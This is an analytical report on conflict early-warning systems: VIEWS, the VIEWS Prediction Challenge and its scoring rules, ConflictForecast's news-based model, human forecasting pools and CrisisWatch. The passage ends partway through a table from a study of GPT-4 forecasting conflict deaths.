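By late 2026 the time limits on provisions in both laws had passed, leaving their renewal to Congress. The Global Fragility Act authorised money for its main fund only through the 2024 fiscal year, and the Wiesel Act's last annual report was due in 2025. The Fragility Act's ten-year strategy was meant to run longer, but the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which was central to it, closed in July 2025. The Early Warning Project's *Statistical Risk Assessment 2024–25* handout quotes the Act's clause on choosing countries, including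 its mention of USAID's administrator among the officials involved. The 2025–26 handout quotes the same clause but replaces that mention with an ellipsis.

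## VIEWS, monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict

VIEWS, which Uppsala University and PRIO run jointly, issues new forecasts every month, while the Early Warning Project publishes one list a year. The VIEWS forecasts estimate how many people will die in fighting rather than whether a crisis will begin. According to Uppsala University, they extend up to three years ahead and cover every country, with more geographic detail for Africa and the Middle East.

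The main forecasts are for "state-based" conflict, in which at least one side is a government. The death counts come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which compiles them mostly from news reports. UCDP puts fighting between non-state groups and deliberate attacks on civilians in separate categories. This separation matters a great deal in Sudan, where VIEWS's data show about 7,200 state-based deaths for roughly the first ten months of 2025. Africanews put the number of people killed in sieges and massacres around El Fasher that year at about 60,000, and many of those deaths would not belong in the state-based total even if UCDP had recorded every one.

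### From data to forecast

VIEWS began as an EU-funded research project. PRIO's *ViEWS* describes the first version, which covered only Africa. A UN commission for Western Asia later paid for an extension to the Middle East, according to CORDIS's report on the EU project, *The Violence Early-Warning System*.

Each month's forecast involves four main steps:

1. The team adds the latest provisional UCDP events to data on past violence, economic and social conditions, climate, geography and political institutions.
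2. Software fills gaps in the data and calculates further variables, such as how many people died nearby or in earlier months.
3. Many sub-models each make a forecast. The code documentation from VIEWS describes a sub-model as a set of variables paired with an algorithm. In the first version, each represented a theme from research on conflict.
4. The system combines the sub-models' forecasts into one, called an ensemble, and publishes it.

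VIEWS forecasts different distances ahead by shifting the data in time. A model that forecasts six months ahead learns from past data that pair each month's predictors with the deaths six months later. The drawback is that long-range models learn from old examples. A model that forecasts 36 months ahead can't learn from any predictors from the last three years, because the deaths 36 months after them aren't yet known.

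Recent violence seems to be by far the most useful input. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, which used VIEWS data to build a rival model, found that the persistence of violence and its spread from nearby areas dominated forecasts up to a year ahead, while slow-changing features of a country added little.

The finer map divides Africa and the Middle East into 13,110 squares about 55 kilometres wide. At this scale, the forecasts can look like a blurred copy of the previous year's map. *The geometry of conflict* gives the example of the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023, where VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares. Only seven squares had that many, and the article's rival model forecast eight such squares.

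Both articles report that their models were more accurate than VIEWS. But each tested its own model, and *The geometry of conflict* compared its model with a VIEWS version that the team has since replaced.

The VIEWS team has not yet extended the finer map to the rest of the world, though in 2024 it expected to do so in 2025. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to a UN-administered fund that supports the system, explains that the database from 2020–21 proved extremely hard to maintain, especially after staff changes, and can't support global forecasts without extensive rewriting. The team has tested the core of a replacement.

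### Seven of the ten deadliest countries

PRIO (2025) says VIEWS has a strong track record because it correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. Since the forecast and actual lists each contain ten countries, the hit rate and precision are both 70% for 2024 and 60% for 2023. Ten countries picked at random would include, on average, about 0.5 of the ten deadliest.

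Random picking is far too weak a benchmark, though, because wars often continue from one year to the next. Anyone could forecast next year's ten deadliest countries by repeating last year's ten, and PRIO doesn't report how accurate that method would have been.

The largest wars provide part of the answer. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists four wars with more than 10,000 deaths in 2023: Russia–Ukraine, Israel–Hamas, Sudan and Myanmar. Sudan's war began in April and the Gaza war in October, so the rule would almost certainly have missed both and identified at most eight of the ten for 2023. A forecast made in late 2022 would probably have missed them too, in which case VIEWS identified six of the other eight.

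The rule should have done better in 2024, when all four of those wars continued. If all four countries were among the ten deadliest in both years, the rule needed only three of the other six places to match VIEWS's score of seven. Those places are harder to forecast. SIPRI counts another 20 conflicts with 1,000 to 9,999 deaths in 2023, so a modest change in the fighting can move a country into or out of the top ten. Still, the rule could easily have scored seven, so VIEWS's record on these lists doesn't show that it adds anything to last year's death counts.

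The lists also give a small war as much weight as a huge one. PRIO (2024) counts 122,000 battle deaths in 2023, including more than 71,000 in Ukraine and some 23,000 in Gaza. A forecast could have left out Gaza, where nearly a fifth of the deaths occurred, and still got nine of the ten countries right. *Trends in State-Based Armed Conflict, 1946–2022* (Obermeier, Strand and Berry, 2023) reports that Ethiopia and Ukraine replaced Yemen, Afghanistan and Syria as the deadliest conflicts, and that the war in Ethiopia alone killed more than 100,000 people in 2022.

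### The forecasts for 2026

In December 2025 PRIO published VIEWS's forecasts of state-based deaths for the following year. For the three countries at the top, it also gave the deaths recorded so far in 2025, which for Palestine/Israel meant January to October:

| Country | Forecast for 2026 | Recorded so far in 2025 | Forecast as a share of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 28,300 | 59,600 | 47% |
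| Palestine/Israel | 7,700 | 14,000 | 55% |
| Sudan | 4,300 | 7,200 | 60% |

The rest of the top ten were, in order, Pakistan (2,000 forecast deaths), Nigeria, Ethiopia, Somalia (1,700), Syria, Yemen and Burkina Faso (1,200).

The top three are in the same order as in 2025, but their forecast deaths are much lower than their 2025 totals. One reason is that each forecast is an average over many possible futures, including some in which the war ends. If a war had an even chance of continuing at 60,000 deaths a year or stopping at once, the average would be 30,000, although neither outcome is close to that. PRIO also attributes part of the drop for Palestine/Israel to the Gaza ceasefire of October 2025, and acknowledges that VIEWS tends to err on the conservative side.

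The forecast for Sudan had more than doubled in a month. Håvard Hegre, who leads the VIEWS team, called it "a clear warning bell" for anyone working on the country. But the situation there was already getting much worse, and the new forecast of 4,300 deaths for the coming year was still well below the number recorded in 2025.

Iran is not among the ten countries on the list. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, less than three months after PRIO published the list. The forecast for the tenth country is only 1,200 deaths, so Iran may well be among the ten deadliest countries of the year.

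A list ranked by average forecast deaths will leave out most new wars, even if the model gives them some probability. A country with a 5% chance of a war that kills 20,000 people and a 95% chance of no deaths has an average of 1,000. That is too low for this top ten, but many governments would want to know about the risk.

Myanmar is also missing, although SIPRI ranked its war among the four largest of 2023. Its absence may reflect a difference between databases rather than a forecast of peace, since estimates of deaths in the same war can vary widely.

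### Two forecasting competitions

The VIEWS team has twice invited other researchers to try to improve its forecasts. The first competition asked for forecasts of the change in deaths from one period to another, which is much harder than forecasting the level. CORDIS reports that the competition attracted 15 teams from the United States and Europe, including political scientists, economists, statisticians and computer scientists. Most of their models were less accurate than a forecast of no change. Hegre and colleagues nonetheless concluded that complex models using large amounts of data were the best single tools for this task, although they were hard to interpret and still missed outbreaks in peaceful places.

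The organisers decided that part of the problem was asking for a single number. Hegre and colleagues compare two forecasts:

- a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120
- a 40% chance of no deaths and a 60% chance of one

A forecast with a 1% chance of 120 deaths, and no deaths otherwise, has an average of 1.2 deaths. That looks almost as harmless as an average of 0.6 with no risk of a large death toll, but only the first forecast would concern a government preparing for a crisis. The second competition, the 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge, therefore asked entrants for a probability for each possible death toll.

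The German foreign ministry funded the challenge. The organisers invited entries in April 2023, teams discussed preliminary results in Berlin that October, and 13 teams submitted 24 final contributions in June 2024. Each forecast consisted of 15 to 1,000 possible death counts for a given place and month. If 30 of 1,000 counts were above 100, for example, the forecast gave a 3% chance of more than 100 deaths. Teams could enter forecasts for all countries, for the squares in Africa and the Middle East, or for both.

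The teams' methods differed widely. One team combined past violence with 15 topics from a large collection of news articles. Another looked for past sequences of violence that resembled the recent one and examined what had followed. David Randahl and Johan Vegelius used Markov models, which treat a country as moving between states such as peace and war with certain probabilities. Two teams from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology relied almost entirely on each country's own recent death counts. According to the summaries of their models in the preprint by Hegre and colleagues, such methods can't forecast a change in trend or an outbreak.

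The live forecasts covered July 2024 to June 2025. Teams had data only up to April 2024, so they forecast three to 14 months ahead. Because one year contains few large changes, they also submitted forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using data up to October of the year before. A committee that included Philip Schrodt and an official from the German foreign ministry was to judge the entries, giving about equal weight to the live year and the earlier ones.

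### How the challenge scored a range of outcomes

The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the squared errors of the forecast chances of "no more than *k* deaths". Hegre and colleagues illustrate it with two forecasts, which score as follows (lower is better):

| Actual deaths | Forecast A: 90% chance of 0, 10% of 101 | Forecast B: 50% chance of 0, 50% of 120 |
|---|---|---|
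| 0 | 1.01 | 30 |
| 101 | 81.81 | 30 |

The top left figure is the sum of Forecast A's squared errors when nobody dies. In that case, the correct probability of "no more than *k* deaths" is 100% for every *k*. Forecast A gives 90% for each of the 101 values from 0 to 100, so the sum is 101 × 0.1² = 1.01.

If the two outcomes are equally common, A averages 41 and B averages 30, so B scores better. But 87% of country-months have no deaths. If the other 13% all had 101 deaths, A would average 11.5 and B would still average 30, so A would score better. The rarer violence is, the greater the scoring advantage for forecasts close to zero.

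Two further measures check other qualities. One looks only at how much probability the forecast gave to roughly the right number. It sorts death counts into 11 ranges, from zero to more than 1,000, and for a forecast of 1,000 possible counts calculates

score = −log₂[(number of forecast counts in the correct range + 1) / 1,011]

The 1 added to each range prevents an infinite penalty when a forecast gives the actual outcome no chance at all.

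The remaining measure scores the interval that should contain the actual number of deaths 90% of the time. The penalty is the width of the interval plus 20 times the distance by which the actual number falls outside it. An interval of 0 to 50 deaths gets a penalty of 50 if 30 people die, and 50 + 20 × 30 = 650 if 80 die.

### Conflictology takes the lead

VIEWS provided several simple benchmarks for comparison. The most successful, Conflictology, takes a place's monthly death counts from the latest 12 months of available data and treats each as equally likely in every month of the forecast. If a country had no deaths in nine of those months and 5, 20 and 60 deaths in the other three, Conflictology would give it a 75% chance of no deaths in any future month and a one in 12 chance each of 5, 20 and 60. Weather forecasters have long used benchmarks of this kind.

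The method uses no information on politics, economics or the news. It also can't predict an outbreak of conflict, because it gives a country with no deaths in those 12 months a 0% chance of any.

In February 2025, when at most seven months of the live year had been scored, PRIO reported that Conflictology was leading for both countries and squares. One of Randahl and Vegelius's Markov models and a Bayesian model by Patrick Brandt were close behind for countries. Models by the Center for Crisis Early Warning at the Bundeswehr University Munich came closest for squares.

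The Munich group later reported in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) that VIEWS's evaluation of the live forecasts ranked the group's models first among all contributions for grid squares. The ranking doesn't show whether they overtook Conflictology, which was a benchmark rather than a contribution.

### Models that beat Conflictology on past data

Mittermaier and colleagues forecast deaths with two models, both built from large collections of decision trees. The first estimates the chance of any deaths in a given square and month, and the second estimates how many there would be if there were any. Each forecast is a set of 1,000 possible death counts. If the chance of any deaths is 3%, 30 of those counts come from the second model and the other 970 are zeros.

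In the tests on 2018 to 2023, their models beat nearly all the benchmarks on all three measures. These are the results on the main score for the version that learned from the whole region at once:

| Year | Tree model | Zero deaths everywhere | Conflictology | Conflictology with neighbouring squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.147 |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.118 | 0.107 |
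| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.132 | 0.128 | 0.123 |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.940 | 0.930 | 0.928 |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.138 | 1.142 | 1.131 |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.224 | 0.524 | 0.250 |

Conflictology did worse than a forecast of zero deaths everywhere in four of the six years, although it led in 2025. Its accuracy depends on how much a year resembles the one before, so it works well while wars last and badly just after a big one ends. Its forecasts for 2023 drew on the last year of the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, which ended in November 2022, so they predicted enormous battles that did not happen. Its forecasts for 2018 drew on months that included the battle for Mosul in Iraq. For the live year, it drew on May 2023 to April 2024, months that included the wars in Sudan and Gaza, both of which continued well into the forecast period.

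The margins are also small enough for the order to change from year to year. Mittermaier and colleagues' best model beat the best benchmark by an average of 0.007 points. To gauge the size of that lead, they simulated forecasts and moved some of the correct warnings to the wrong squares. Misplacing another 10% of the warnings worsened the score by 0.018 points at the 2018 level of violence and by 0.027 at the 2023 level. On that scale, the model's lead equaled about eight percentage points of accuracy in 2018 and three in 2023, which is a real improvement but one that a single year's results could easily hide.

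Hindsight may also have helped the models on past data. The teams had presented their results for 2018 to 2021 at the Berlin workshop, months before they submitted their final versions. One of the Karlsruhe teams chose a setting for its model by minimising the error on the test data, according to the preprint's summary. Conflictology has almost nothing to adjust, so it benefits little from hindsight and performs nearly as well in live use.

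One of the tree models' apparent advantages is mostly an artefact of the scoring. On the score for forecasting roughly the right number of deaths, where lower is better, they scored between 0.07 and 0.10, while Conflictology scored about 0.86. The scoring sorts a model's possible counts into 11 ranges and adds one extra count to each, which penalises Conflictology because it supplies only 12 counts. Even when it correctly forecasts no deaths, its score is −log₂(13/23) = 0.82, compared with 0.014 for the same forecast made with 1,000 counts.

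The model's advantage in countries with violence is more convincing. Mittermaier and colleagues ranked their main model, a tree model, against five benchmarks within each country. Across all countries, it came fifth of the six on the main score. About half of the countries had no violence, so a forecast of zero was perfect there, and the tree model came last because it always leaves a small chance of deaths. In countries with violence, it had the best average rank, at 2.4, compared with 2.8 for Conflictology with neighbouring squares and 3.6 for ordinary Conflictology.

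Giving peaceful places a small chance of deaths barely worsens the model's average score, but that chance is the only part of the forecast that could warn of a first outbreak of violence. The warning is often weak. For example, the model put the chance of any deaths below 1% in one grid square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, before a significant number of people died there. Like other systems, the model was better at predicting where violence would happen than when.

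### Tigray and Sudan

*ViEWS2020* evaluated VIEWS's live forecasts only through December 2019, 11 months before the war in Tigray began. The challenge is a rough substitute, because its forecasts for 2021 used data only up to October 2020, the last month before the war.

None of the models in the table came close to predicting the scale of the killing. From 2018 to 2020, the tree model scored 10% to 12% better than a forecast of zero deaths everywhere. In 2021 it scored less than 2% better. The 2023 forecasts scored 4% better, using data that ended about six months before the war in Sudan began and a year before the war in Gaza.

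The way UCDP records deaths exaggerates the failure in 2021. When a forecast is always zero, its errors equal the death counts, so the largest count must be at least the mean squared error divided by the mean error. For 2021 that is 81,845 / 0.94, which means at least about 87,000 deaths were recorded in one square in one month, out of roughly 148,000 for the whole region that year. Fighting in one square is unlikely to have killed that many people in a month, so UCDP probably assigned deaths from a long stretch of the Tigray war to a single place and date.

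That one entry accounts for more than half of the average error in 2021, and no model could have forecast where the database would put it. A similar entry late in 2022 distorted the forecasts of another benchmark, which repeats the latest month's count. That benchmark's errors for 2023 add up to about 1.5 million deaths, mostly because it forecast the same enormous toll for every month.

### What users do with the forecasts

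Hegre and colleagues write that organisations use conflict forecasts to try to prevent escalation or, "more realistically", to prepare for its consequences. According to PRIO, the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS forecasts for internal planning, among other things. More than 2,300 people downloaded the forecasts from a UN humanitarian data site in 2025.

PRIO reports that several organisations working in crisis areas consider the forecasts when making decisions, but that because of political sensitivities it has "no means to know exactly what role the VIEWS forecasts play". It names one exception, a project with the UN Food and Agriculture Organization to build the forecasts into a fund's rules for releasing money.

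The UN-administered fund asked PRIO to rate, from 1 to 5, how much its work had informed funding decisions and how much it had led to earlier or better-targeted help. PRIO gave itself a 3 ("moderate extent") on both, but said both times that it couldn't tell what users had decided. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of whether VIEWS has helped anyone.

PRIO also notes that users find a forecast hard to interpret without a threshold or a baseline. An official who reads that 1,700 people will probably die in fighting in Somalia next year needs to know whether that number is unusual and what number should prompt action. PRIO has discussed adding the forecasts to a UN alert service that would notify users when the risk of escalation crosses a set level, but in early 2026 the plan still depended on funding.

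## ConflictForecast and outbreaks in peaceful countries

ConflictForecast focuses on countries without recent violence, where Conflictology can never give a warning. The economists Hannes Mueller of the Institute for Economic Analysis in Barcelona and Christopher Rauh of the University of Cambridge developed its method. The project publishes monthly forecasts for more than 170 countries on its website.

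### The conflict trap and the hard problem

*The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) uses UCDP's death counts, as VIEWS does, but adds together all three of UCDP's categories of violence. It defines an onset as a month with at least one such death that comes after a month with none. By this definition there were 2,112 onsets from 1989 to 2020, in 3.8% of the country-months in which one could have occurred.

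Nearly all outbreaks of violence followed earlier violence, and almost 90% came within two years of it. In the month after violence ends, the risk of a new outbreak is close to 40%. The risk is 0.5% a month for countries that have been at peace for more than two years, and about 0.2% after ten years. Researchers call this cycle of relapse the conflict trap. Mueller and Rauh use the term "hard problem" for forecasting violence in countries outside the trap. In their main tests, these are countries with no recorded deaths from conflict for ten years.

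The definition of an onset exaggerates the trap somewhat. A war that resumes after even one month without a recorded death counts as a new onset, so some of the 40% are continuations of the same war. An earlier version of the study, Mueller and Rauh (2019), used quarters instead of months and had only 739 onsets of any violence, though it also covered slightly fewer years and left out Syria.

The falling risk also doesn't prove that violence itself causes more violence. Countries prone to conflict tend to relapse early and leave the group still at peace, so those left after ten years are mostly the stable ones. The average risk would therefore fall even if no country's own risk ever changed.

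### From four million articles to a probability

The 2021 model learns from 4.26 million English-language articles. About 82% come from BBC Monitor, which translates broadcasts, newspapers and social media from more than 150 countries. The rest come from the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Economist and LatinNews. Each month the model goes through these steps:

1. Software sorts the vocabulary into 30 topics. It treats a topic as a set of word probabilities and an article as a mixture of topics, and looks for the topics that best explain which words appear together. One topic gives high probabilities to "kill" and "terrorist", another to "export" and "tariff". Mueller and Rauh label these "terror" and "trade", but the labels don't affect the forecast.
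2. The model calculates what share of each country's news that month belongs to each topic. It also keeps a running total for each topic, in which every month counts for 80% as much as the one after it:

   running total = this month's share + 0.8 × last month's share + 0.8² × the share before that + …

3. It counts the months since the country's last death, its last month with at least 50 deaths and its last month with at least 500.
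4. A random forest of 400 decision trees turns all this, along with the amount of news, into a probability of an onset.

A simplified tree in the paper shows how the last step works. It first splits the country-months by how much of their news was about international relations. An onset followed in 4.1% of those with little such news and in 1.9% of the others. Further splits divide each group, and the tree's forecast for a country is the share of country-months in its final group that were followed by an onset. The trees in the actual model have up to eight levels of splits.

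The trees tend to use the time since the last violence in their early splits and the topics in later ones. The same news can therefore change the forecast differently for a country that left a war last year than for one that has been peaceful for decades. A logistic regression can't easily do this. Its AUC on hard cases was 0.74 with news alone and fell to 0.64 when Mueller and Rauh added conflict history, while the random forest scored 0.79 both times. This is better evidence that a complex method can help than the other civil-war studies in which Kapoor and Narayanan found errors, because Mueller and Rauh trained every forecast only on earlier data and the random forest's advantage has a clear explanation.

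### Why fading topics carry information

News about terror takes up almost twice its usual share in the month before a hard onset. News about the economy, trade, transport and international relations takes up less than usual. The shares must add up to 100%, so the increase in terror news explains part of the drop in other topics.

But a decline in coverage of ordinary topics can also reveal trouble that nobody thought to look for. A succession dispute, a wave of strikes and a religious quarrel share little vocabulary, yet any of them may push trade deals out of the news. ICEWS, by contrast, counts event types that its designers chose in advance. In the 2019 version, Mueller and Rauh found that more than 40 variables built from event data forecast no better than the news topics, though combining the two somewhat improved forecasts of larger outbreaks.

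The return of ordinary topics to the news is also informative. In Angola, news about violence dropped sharply after the 2002 ceasefire, but economic news picked up only some years later. The model uses such changes to lower its forecasts for stabilising countries, which reduces false alarms.

### Results for all onsets and for hard ones

Mueller and Rauh tested the model by replaying history. They forecast February 2005 from data up to January, added a month of data, retrained the model, forecast March, and so on until August 2020. These are the AUCs:

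| Event and period | Cases | News alone | History alone | Both (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any death, next month | All | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.92 (0.91–0.93) |
| | Hard | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.79 (0.71–0.86) |
| Any death, within a year | All | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.96 (0.95–0.97) |
| | Hard | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.71 (0.60–0.81) |
| At least 50 deaths in a month | All | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 (0.96–0.97) |
| | Hard | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.86 (0.77–0.94) |

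For all onsets together, adding the four million articles to three counts of months does not measurably improve the forecasts. For hard onsets in the next month, history alone is barely better than chance, and all of the skill comes from the news. The news helps less a year ahead, when a warning would be most useful. Mueller and Rauh call its contribution to year-ahead forecasts of hard onsets significant, but the combined model's interval overlaps heavily with the interval for history alone (0.53–0.71).

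News also predicted hard cases better than the kind of variables used in the Political Instability Task Force's 2010 model. Where both kinds of data were available, a model using news scored 0.82, and one using infant mortality, political institutions and conflicts in neighbouring countries scored 0.69. The second score is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.54 to 0.84.

In the first four rows, a single death can count as an onset, for instance in a terrorist attack, and few governments would send mediators or peacekeepers over that. The results look better for outbreaks with at least 50 deaths, but there the "hard" cases are all countries that have had no month with 50 deaths for ten years, including those where an insurgency already kills 20 people a month. The model also uses the latest death count, and low-level violence is a strong sign of a larger outbreak. The AUC of 0.86 therefore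 doesn't show that the model can predict a war in a peaceful country.

### False alarms per correct warning

Precision matters more than AUC to anyone acting on the warnings. The 2019 version reports precision for forecasts a year ahead. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics*, from 2024, reports it for the running system, which uses 15 topics and counts an onset as hard after five years of peace. The last column shows false alarms per correct warning, calculated as (1 − precision) / precision.

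| Onsets forecast a year ahead | Hit rate | Precision | False alarms per correct warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, any death (2019) | 10–50% | 50–60% | 0.7–1 |
| All, at least 50 deaths in a quarter (2019) | 10–50% | 60–80% | 0.25–0.7 |
| Hard, either size (2019) | 10–50% | 10–20% | 4–9 |
| All, armed conflict (2024) | Just over 50% | Over 80% | Under 0.25 |
| Hard, armed conflict (2024) | 20% | About 20% | About 4 |

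At the threshold in the last row, the running system would catch two of every ten hard onsets and raise about eight false alarms, so its precision would be about 20%. That is much better than guessing, because the base rate is only a few percent, but far worse than the 80% precision for all onsets, which a reader might mistake for the system's accuracy.

The system makes a new year-ahead forecast every month, so its warnings about a country are not all separate judgements. A country that stays on the list for six months without an outbreak adds six false alarms, and one outbreak foreseen well in advance can produce several correct warnings.

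The threshold for "armed conflict" in the 2024 rows is 0.5 deaths per million inhabitants in a month, which is about 700 deaths in India and one in a country of two million people. Scaling by population avoids the Early Warning Project's bias towards populous countries, but a single killing in a very small country can then count as armed conflict.

The 2024 scores may also slightly overstate how well the model forecasts. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* describes choosing the model's settings by their performance in the first years after 2010, which are also part of the test. The 2021 paper avoided this problem by choosing its settings using data from before its test began.

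### A missed onset, a false alarm and two early warnings

Mueller and Rauh give Belarus as an example of an onset the model missed. UCDP recorded the onset in August 2020, and the forecast risk then jumped because Belarus now had a recent history of violence.

Lesotho in 2014 counts as a false alarm because UCDP recorded no conflict onset there that year. The model's risk estimate rose during a deep political crisis, which included gunfire on 30 August in what people described as a coup attempt. The warning would probably still have been useful to a diplomat looking for a crisis to mediate.

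In Tunisia and Cameroon, the forecast risk stayed above the researchers' threshold for intervention, just under 5% a month, for a long time before political violence began. Mueller and Rauh call these partial successes. Monthly scoring counts each of those early warnings as a false alarm, although they would have given a slow prevention programme time to work.

### Colombia and Indonesia

*The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* (Bazzi, Blair and colleagues, 2019) tested whether poor data explains why new outbreaks are so hard to forecast. The study used the two countries with the richest local data, Colombia and Indonesia. It combined two decades of detailed records of different types of violence with hundreds of risk factors measured every year, and used several machine-learning methods to forecast local violence a year ahead.

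The models reliably identified places where violence was persistently high. They performed best with detailed histories of violence, but social and economic data were a good substitute. However, they predicted new outbreaks and escalations poorly, and Bazzi and colleagues concluded that even these "best case" scenarios fell short of a workable early-warning system.

The World (2019), a news outlet, reports that the researchers largely dismiss the idea that more data would solve the problem, because the models predicted timing just as badly when trained on only the first couple of years. They suggest that war may be irrational and therefore hard to predict with models based on logic. This is not very convincing, since a random forest is a method for finding patterns and doesn't depend on anyone being rational. They also suggest, more plausibly, that each side may hold off attacking at a given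 place and time if it believes the other side is likely to do the same. The timing of attacks would then depend partly on what each side expects of the other, which yearly risk factors can't show.

These results are compatible with those of Mueller and Rauh. Bazzi and colleagues used yearly risk factors to forecast which localities within a country would turn violent, whereas ConflictForecast uses monthly news to rank whole countries. An AUC of 0.79 with one warning in five correct shows real skill, but Bazzi and colleagues might still not call it workable.

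### The live record

The 2024 article's scores for whole countries all come from retrospective tests. The yearly AUC for armed conflict did not change dramatically over the test period, which includes the Arab uprisings and the pandemic, and the AUC for hard onsets shows no clear trend. The Political Instability Task Force's 2010 model, by contrast, became less accurate after the decade used to test it. Monthly retraining may be one reason for the difference, but ConflictForecast's overall AUC also depends heavily on recent violence, which remained a good predictor throughout.

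The only live forecasts scored in the article are for map squares of the size that VIEWS uses. The website began publishing these in March 2022, and because each is for a year ahead, only three months of forecasts could be scored. They had an AUC of 0.97, and at a hit rate of 50%, about three-quarters of the flagged squares did have a death. But this isn't evidence about peaceful countries, because the test includes squares where fighting was already under way. The three forecasts also cover largely the same violence, since they were made within a few months of each other.

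Conflict Forecast's *The Project* says its approach performed "extremely well" in a VIEWS competition. Entrants in that competition predicted changes in the number of deaths in Africa, so it didn't test forecasts of outbreaks in peaceful countries either.

### What a warning adds to what officials know

If fighting in a country stopped last month, the officials who follow it already know that it may start again. A 40% forecast of renewed fighting is probably right, but it gives them little reason to do anything they weren't already considering. Recent deaths and a long record of war make these cases easy to predict, but they also bring the country to every ministry's attention without a model. Mueller and Rauh note that the present system of peacekeeping is already geared towards such cases.

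In a country that has been peaceful for ten years, a warning might be the first sign of danger that an official abroad notices. It could come while mediation is still relatively easy, before positions have hardened. If violence makes further violence more likely, preventing the first outbreak would also prevent some of the later ones. But these warnings are the most likely to be wrong, so an official who receives one has more reason to investigate it than to act on it immediately.

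ConflictForecast publishes two versions of each national forecast, one based on news and conflict history and one on news alone. The combined version is more accurate on average but reacts less to news from a peaceful country. The 2024 article recommends the news-only version to users looking for surprises. That version is also sometimes more precise on hard onsets at very low hit rates.

For countries already in the trap, officials might learn more from a forecast that violence will decline, for example when deciding whether peacekeepers can leave. ConflictForecast also predicts deaths per inhabitant over the next three months, but it rarely predicts declines correctly. In the replayed tests, the combined version correctly predicted 7% of declines and the news-only version 19%.

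## Models compared with human forecasters and language models

An official who doubts a model's warning can consult a regional expert, a crowd of forecasters or, more recently, an AI system. It is hard to tell whether any of these would forecast better, because they have rarely been tested on the same questions as the conflict models.

### Experts and crowds on mass killing

At a US Holocaust Memorial Museum seminar in 2011, Jay Ulfelder argued that statistical models should give more accurate warnings of genocide than expert judgment, though never precise enough to pinpoint where to act (Ulfelder 2011, *Making a Case for (Imperfect) Statistical Modeling*). At the same seminar, the psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed that country experts supply the facts and arguments and that forecasting specialists turn them into probabilities (Tetlock 2011, *Expert Judgment in Early Warnings of Mass Violence*).

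The Early Warning Project later ran an opinion pool alongside its model. Participants gave the probability of a new mass killing in a given country, saw what others thought and could revise their answers at any time. The pool's forecasts could change within days in response to news, while most of the model's data changed once a year. In an interview with The Monkey Cage, Ulfelder said that early in 2014 the pool had rated Iraq and Myanmar as two of the most likely places for a new mass killing by a state. Those two countries came closest to having one that year, but neither had a clear onset, so strictly speaking both warnings were false alarms.

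The Early Warning Project's *Opinion Pool Update* reports that 317 people made 7,025 forecasts about 16 countries after the pool was relaunched in April 2017. Some questions still attracted very few people. On Good Judgment Open, the website that hosted the pool, only 29 people forecast whether an armed group would kill at least 1,000 civilians in Mali between October 2018 and September 2019. Their final forecast was 10%, and the answer was no. That gives a Brier score of 0.01, close to the perfect score of 0 that a forecast of 0% would have earned. Still, 10% seems high for a final forecast when the period was almost over. The 29 people made only 57 forecasts in total, so many had probably stopped updating. A similar question for the year to March 2020 drew 69 people, whose final forecast was 6.5%.

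These scores can't be compared with the model's because the Mali questions covered one kind of perpetrator over 12 months, while the model covers all perpetrators over two years.

The Early Warning Project also ran an annual survey that showed people two countries at a time and asked which was more likely to have a new mass killing. This produced a ranking much like the model's, but the project's *Early Warning Comparison Survey* says its accuracy is unknown. In December 2021, at most 41 people cast 1,148 votes, down from 10,825 votes in 2018. Only seven votes separated Iraq, ranked first, from Sierra Leone, ranked 30th.

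Eleven of the survey's top 30 countries already had a mass killing under way, so the project suspected that voters had confused new killings with ongoing ones. They may have, but the model's top 30 included 13 such countries. Ranking them highly can be reasonable, because most of the recent onsets were in such countries.

Human forecasters have a better chance of improving on a yearly model once a crisis is visible, because they can use news that the model doesn't have. Rao (2026), in *Revenge of the Experts*, argues that they should start from what happened in earlier crises rather than from the risk in an ordinary year. Of the international crises since 1945 in one long-running dataset, 17% reached full-scale war and about another quarter led to serious clashes. Crises that began with violence reached one of those two levels 61% of the time, compared with 19% for those that began with a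 non-violent military move such as a mobilisation. These figures cover crises between states, so a forecaster working on a fragile state would need similar figures for events such as disputed elections or mutinies.

### CrisisWatch alerts

CrisisWatch is probably the best-known warning bulletin written by human analysts. The International Crisis Group, a non-profit that studies conflicts, has published it every month since September 2003. It covers more than 70 conflicts and vulnerable countries, uses arrows to show whether each got better or worse in the past month, and issues alerts for the month ahead.

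For the bulletin's 20th anniversary, Crisis Group defended its accuracy with accounts of Ethiopia, Haiti and Yemen. Three cases chosen afterwards can't establish a hit rate or precision, because they leave out false alarms and missed crises. Nobody outside the organisation seems to have published a test of the alerts.

Such a test would be fairly easy. Each edition's arrows show whether the situations that had an alert a month earlier got worse, and 70 situations give 840 observations a year. Since Crisis Group assigns both the alerts and the arrows, a careful tester would also check them against recorded deaths. But the alerts don't include probabilities, so nobody can test their calibration.

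### GPT-4 on five countries

In *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict*, Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025) tested how well GPT-4 could forecast conflict in five countries from 2020 to 2024. For each month, the model estimated the number of deaths and predicted whether the conflict would escalate, de-escalate, stay stable or give way to peace.

In one run GPT-4 had only what it had learned in training. In the other, the researchers gave it material on the previous three months: a summary of relevant news articles, two measures of the tone of events and coverage, and weekly death counts. The counts came from ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data), a project that records political violence and protests, as did the deaths used for scoring. These were the average errors:

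| Country | Error without retrieved material (deaths a month) | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 447 | 447 |
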